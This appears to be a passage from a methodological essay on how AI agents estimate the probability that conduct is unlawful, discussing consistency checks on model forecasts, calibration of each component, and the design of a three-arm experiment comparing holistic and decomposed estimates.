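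The same distinction limits what the result can show about splitting. If every attempt gives the drums a 0.6 chance of containing solvent, that probability isn't a crux, but the agent still has to include it. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, relied mostly on small models, and didn't test whether finding better cruxes improves forecasts. They are confident about the direction of the gap but not its size, because the gap changed by about ten points when they repeated part of the Metaculus test.

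The waste rule already supplies the main parts of a legality estimate, so the finding matters more when an agent decides how to divide up the interpretive question. It may list the statute's definition, its purpose and two precedents but miss an exemption that makes its answers vary. Running the whole assessment several times and comparing the reasons would be a better way to find that exemption than asking for a list at the start.

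### Checking that the parts fit together

A developer can test whether a model's probabilities agree with one another before anyone knows what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) ask a model several related questions separately and check whether the answers obey the rules of probability. One check uses the chain rule for two events, and another extends it to three, the number needed for a sanction probability. Both compare a recomposed estimate with a holistic one. For the drums, the model would give the chance that they contain solvent, the chance that the rule covers the transfer if they do, and, in a fresh conversation, the chance that both are true. Answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30 would be consistent, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

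Small differences are normal, so Paleka and colleagues needed a measure of how serious an inconsistency is. They imagine a trader who bets against the model's probabilities as if they were prices, and calculate the profit the trader could guarantee whatever happens. If c is the product of the two separate probabilities and h is the holistic estimate, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(c × h) + √((1 − c)(1 − h)))

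The profit is zero when c and h are equal. A model fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01. With a product of 0.30, a holistic estimate of 0.39 gives a profit of about 0.009 and passes, while an estimate of 0.40 gives about 0.011 and fails.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the two-event check on 41% of the sets of questions based on forecasting sites and 66% of those based on news articles. For the three-event check, the figures were 30% and 54%.

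Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent models were more accurate. They compared over a dozen combinations of model and prompt, and calculated the correlation between each one's inconsistency and its Brier score. The ranges below cover two sets of questions and two ways of measuring inconsistency:

| Check | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Chain rule, two events | 0.69 to 0.92 |
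| Chain rule, three events | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Law of total probability | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | −0.36 to 0.67 |

The chain-rule checks tracked accuracy much more reliably than most of the others, perhaps partly because they are harder to pass by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything will pass the last two checks in the table but fail the chain-rule check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

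This contrasts with the human study by Wright and colleagues, in which consistent people weren't reliably better forecasters. But the correlation compares models with one another, and a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. It doesn't show that a particular forecast is right whenever its parts agree. A model could give consistent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 and still be wrong because the drums contained only water.

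Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o-mini's inconsistent answers with the nearest consistent ones. It became more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but not reliably on other rules. They tried only three rules, and the chain rule wasn't one of them, so it's still unknown whether correcting for it would help.

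Applying their method to the drums shows why it might not. If the model answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.40, the corrected figures are about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35. The corrected estimate lies between the product (0.30) and the holistic estimate (0.40), as people's estimates tend to, so it would keep part of any double count. A failed check is therefore most useful as a reason to recheck how the model got its figures.

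### Calibration and stability in legal judgments

None of these five studies tests the split into fact, law and enforcement, or compares asking a model about each element of a legal claim with asking it about the whole case.

A legal agent needs to be stable as well as calibrated. A stable agent gives about the same estimate when nothing relevant has changed, even if someone rewords the question. On the general forecasting questions, o1-mini failed more than half of the checks that compared its answers to two wordings of the same question, and more than half of those that compared its answers for an event and its opposite.

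This kind of instability could change what a legal agent does. Suppose the agent refuses any shipment with more than a 20% chance of being unlawful. If a manager asks whether a shipment is unlawful, the agent gives a 15% chance and approves it. If she asks whether the same shipment is lawful, the agent gives a 75% chance, which implies a 25% chance that it is unlawful, so the agent refuses it.

The developer can reduce random variation by asking several times in fresh conversations and averaging the answers. If single answers typically vary by 6 points and the errors are unrelated, the average of four will vary by about 3. Averaging won't correct estimates that are always too high. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o kept following precedent however they changed the prompt. This consistency in its decisions doesn't show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

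The developer should measure calibration separately for each of the three probabilities, because a model might be well calibrated on chemistry but overconfident about statutes. The developer can check the factual probability against a laboratory test of what is in the drums, the interpretive probability against a court's ruling on what "waste" means, and the enforcement probability against a regulator's files on what happened after inspectors confirmed a violation.

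Keeping a separate record for each component would give splitting a practical advantage. Suppose that when the model puts the interpretive probability at 50%, courts rule against the conduct only 35% of the time. The agent can replace its 0.5 with 0.35, which lowers the violation probability for the drums from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. A record of holistic estimates would show an error, but not whether the model had misjudged the chemistry or the law. But the correction needs many rulings on similar questions, and for many rules there won't be enough.

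### A test with three arms

A direct test would give the same model the same case files and have it estimate the chance of an adverse ruling in three ways. The figures in this table are invented:

| Arm | What happens | Estimate for the drums |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | The model reads the file and gives one probability | 0.38 |
| Multiplied | The model estimates each part, and a program multiplies them | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
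| Parts shown | The model sees the file and its estimates of the parts, then gives one probability | 0.34 |

The last two arms should use the same estimates of the parts. Any difference between them would then come from the final step, where one uses arithmetic and the other uses judgment. The researchers should take the parts from the wording of each rule, so that the test doesn't also depend on how well the model chooses them.

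The cases should come from tribunals that give separate findings on the facts and the law. Appeals are good for testing interpretive probabilities, but they usually treat the facts as settled. The rulings should also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may remember them. Bosse and colleagues stored their web research and later had different models forecast from it. Researchers could do the same here, so every arm sees only what was available before the hearing.

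The questions should be worded so that each arm estimates what the tribunal will find, because courts don't always multiply probabilities. In the earlier example of a civil case where nobody can test the drums, a model that correctly gave a 0.30 chance of a violation would score worse than one that predicted the court's finding. The multiplied arm should estimate the chance of each finding, assuming the tribunal has made the earlier ones.

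Each arm should use the same amount of computation. For a rule with two parts, the parts-shown arm needs three answers from the model. The holistic arm should therefore average three attempts, and the multiplied arm could use its spare answer to estimate one part again. If the holistic arm then does as well as the parts-shown arm, extra computation is a likely explanation for the gain from subquestions.

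The test would need many cases. For each case, researchers would calculate the difference between two arms' Brier scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, and the true average difference is d, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

(2.8 × s ÷ d)²

In the prompt experiment, s was about 0.13 for Event Decomposition. Detecting an improvement of 0.009, the size of the gain from subquestions, would take about 1,600 cases, and detecting an improvement of 0.02 would take about 330. A test with 50 cases would detect only very large effects.

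Researchers should also decide in advance to compare results on two-element and five-element rules. If multiplying the probabilities works well for short rules but gives estimates that are too low for long ones, developers would know when to stop multiplying.

Tribunal rulings can't test a model's estimate of the enforcement probability, because someone has already enforced the law in every case that reaches a tribunal. Researchers would need a regulator to audit randomly chosen companies, then check how many of the violations the audit found were ones its ordinary inspectors had already found and pursued. The model would estimate the chance of enforcement for each violation without seeing the inspectors' files.

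The cases would also be harder to decide than most of an agent's work, because parties tend to settle the obvious ones, so the arm that does best on them might not do best on routine shipments. Researchers could add routine disputes by paying retired judges to decide them from the files, although those decisions would show only the judges' opinions, not how a court with authority over the case would have ruled.
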